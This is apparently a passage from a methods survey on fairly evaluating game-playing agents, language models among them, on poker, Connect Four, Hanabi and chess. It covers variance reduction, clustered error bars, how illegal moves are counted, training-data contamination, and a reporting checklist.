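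The remaining variance comes from the players' own random choices, such as whether player one happened to call with the queen this time. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects for these choices too when their probabilities are known. When a player's policy is known, it also averages over the other cards that player could have held while betting the same way. AIVAT needs the exact policy of only one player, so a researcher can use it to test a language model against an equilibrium policy without knowing the model's probabilities.

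Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on Leduc Hold'em. In self-play between equilibrium players, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 3.51 chips to 2.33, and AIVAT with one known policy reduced it to 0.006. That was the best case, because the estimates of each situation's value came from the same policies that were playing. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.76 to 1.44, so the same precision still takes about one sixteenth as many games.

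Reducing variance matters most in large games. The poker program Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin, but even after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at no-limit poker, estimates that its results from 5,000 hands with the variance-reduction method AIVAT are as precise as results from about 150,000 hands without it.

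The corrections average to zero only if the researcher chooses the value estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead fitted the estimates to the hands being evaluated, 10,000 published hands played by the poker program Pluribus and 13 professionals. Under one set of estimates, all 14 players won more than 2,000 milli-big-blinds a hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other sets could make any given player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. Kuhn Poker doesn't require fitted estimates, since the table above is exact.

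### Hands that share a deal are not independent

Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to play each deal twice with the seats exchanged, as Dai and colleagues did in Leduc Hold'em. In Kuhn Poker between equilibrium players, 500 such pairs give a margin of error of about 0.03 chips, compared with 0.07 for 1,000 separate hands.

The precision gained from mirrored games depends on how much the deal affects the result. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) estimated this gain for 11 tabletop games by fixing the random seed behind the shuffles and dice rolls. For poker, mirrored games narrowed the 95 per cent interval for a win rate after 1,000 games from 6.2 to 3.5 percentage points. In the other ten games, the interval narrowed by at most 0.6 points.

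The usual formula gives a margin of error that is too wide for mirrored pairs and much too narrow for repeated deals or repeated copies of one Connect Four game. Suppose an agent plays 100 random deals of Kuhn Poker ten times each, always in the same seat. Treating these as 1,000 independent hands gives a margin of 0.07 chips. The correct margin is about 0.21 chips, because the hands include only 100 independent deals.

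*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general correction. For scores *s*ᵢ that fall into clusters *c*, such as all hands from one deal,

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/*n*²) × Σ over *c* of Σ over *i* ≠ *j* in *c* of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

The extra term is positive when hands in a cluster tend to have similar results and negative when they tend to have opposite results. If the clusters are the same size, a simpler method is to average each cluster and treat each average as one observation.

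Sharing seeds also helps when two agents face the same opponent separately, because the comparison then depends less on who got the better cards. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing helps only when the two results on a seed are positively correlated.

If an agent remembers earlier hands, its results in different hands are dependent even when the cards are dealt afresh. In *Game Arena*, each pair of models played 20,000 hands in blocks of 100, and each model could read all the earlier hands in its block. *Game Arena* therefore estimated margins by resampling whole blocks. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with an interval from 40 to 54 even after 180,000 hands.

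### Illegal moves

A trained network normally chooses from a list of legal moves, but a language model writes its move as text, which may name a full column in Connect Four or no move at all. Tests usually count this as a loss, sometimes after a few retries, so failures to give a legal move can decide a large share of games. In *ChessArena* (2025), 31.1 per cent of decisive games ended because a model could not give a legal move, and only 25.2 per cent ended in checkmate. Models also made many more illegal moves when the prompt did not list the legal ones.

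The penalty for invalid replies depends heavily on the length of the game. Suppose a model gives an invalid reply on 2 per cent of its turns, and each invalid reply loses the game. In Kuhn Poker it makes at most two decisions a hand, so at least 96 per cent of hands are unaffected. In Connect Four, where it makes 20 moves a game, it completes only 67 per cent of its games without an invalid reply. Two copies playing Hanabi together, and needing 70 turns to finish, complete 24 per cent of their games.

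Tests also differ in how they handle illegal moves. In *Game Arena*, a model that fails four times to give a legal chess move loses the game, while in poker a second illegal action in a row counts as a check or a fold. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which includes Connect Four against a solver, ended a game only after ten illegal moves in a row, and almost no model lost that way.

Small details of the program that runs the game also matter. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at Connect Four with several ways of reporting a failed move. When the prompt repeated the failed move verbatim, 32 per cent of the model's moves were illegal and it succeeded in 62 per cent of its games. When the program described the failure in general terms and blocked repeats, 5 per cent were illegal and it succeeded in 88 per cent. These success rates are close to 5/8 and 7/8, which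 suggests eight games per setting, so the gain may be only two games. The fall in illegal moves is more convincing.

A model that often makes illegal moves may also play badly, and restricting it to legal moves shows whether it does. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested this with small language models on a newly invented strategy game. When the models could answer freely, two of them gave invalid replies on about 98 per cent of their turns and won no games. Once restricted to legal moves, the models lost every game to a simple rule-based player and did worse than a player choosing legal moves at random.

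Leaving out the games with illegal moves is a poor solution. In *Game Arena*, weak chess models made most of their invalid attempts late in the game, when positions were complicated. Dropping those games would remove the positions that the models found hardest.

### Solved games in the training data

A language model's training data may include the solution to a game used to test it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which are trained only on raw text, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that test material also reaches models indirectly, through blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions.

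Kuhn Poker is an obvious candidate for memorisation, because its solution has been public since 1950 and the whole policy is 12 numbers. Connect Four is harder to memorise. Many web pages recommend that the first player open in the centre, but no text could list the best move in 4.5 trillion positions. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) makes the same argument for puzzle games such as Tetris and Sokoban, where it considers overlap with training data negligible because there are so many possible states. This argument applies to the middle of a game but not to the opening. In *Game Arena*, all the chess models favoured the Sicilian Defence. They also rarely made illegal moves early on, which *Game Arena* partly attributes to memorised openings. Starting from 20 different openings left the ranking nearly unchanged, so memorised openings did not decide the result in that case.

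There is little direct evidence on how much language models rely on recall in the four games. The closest finding is that they could recall Hanabi's human conventions better than they could apply them. No study described here has measured how much of a model's Kuhn Poker play is recall.

A researcher could test whether a model has memorised a solution by changing the rules slightly. In Kuhn Poker, if the ante is 2 chips and the bet is 3, player two should bluff with the jack three times in seven instead of one in three, and player one should call with the queen one time in seven. A model that had memorised the standard solution would probably keep bluffing one time in three. Matches against an equilibrium player would not expose the error, so the researcher would have to measure exploitability. In Connect Four, an eight-column board works well because the second player wins on it with perfect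 play.

### What a comparison should state

A paper that compares agents on these games should give:

- the exact rules and software version, including how a lost Hanabi game scores
- raw scores for each game and each seat, next to any normalised ones, with the floors and ceilings and the reason for choosing them
- exploitability or solver-based error rates wherever a program can calculate them
- the opponents or partners, and how much each counts in an average or rating
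- the number of games, of different deals or openings, and of training runs, and how the margin of error treats results that share any of these
- the value estimates behind any variance reduction, and when the researchers fixed them
- how much tuning each agent received
- for language models, the full prompt, whether it lists the legal moves, the number of retries, the share of illegal replies and what each one costs, and results under altered rules
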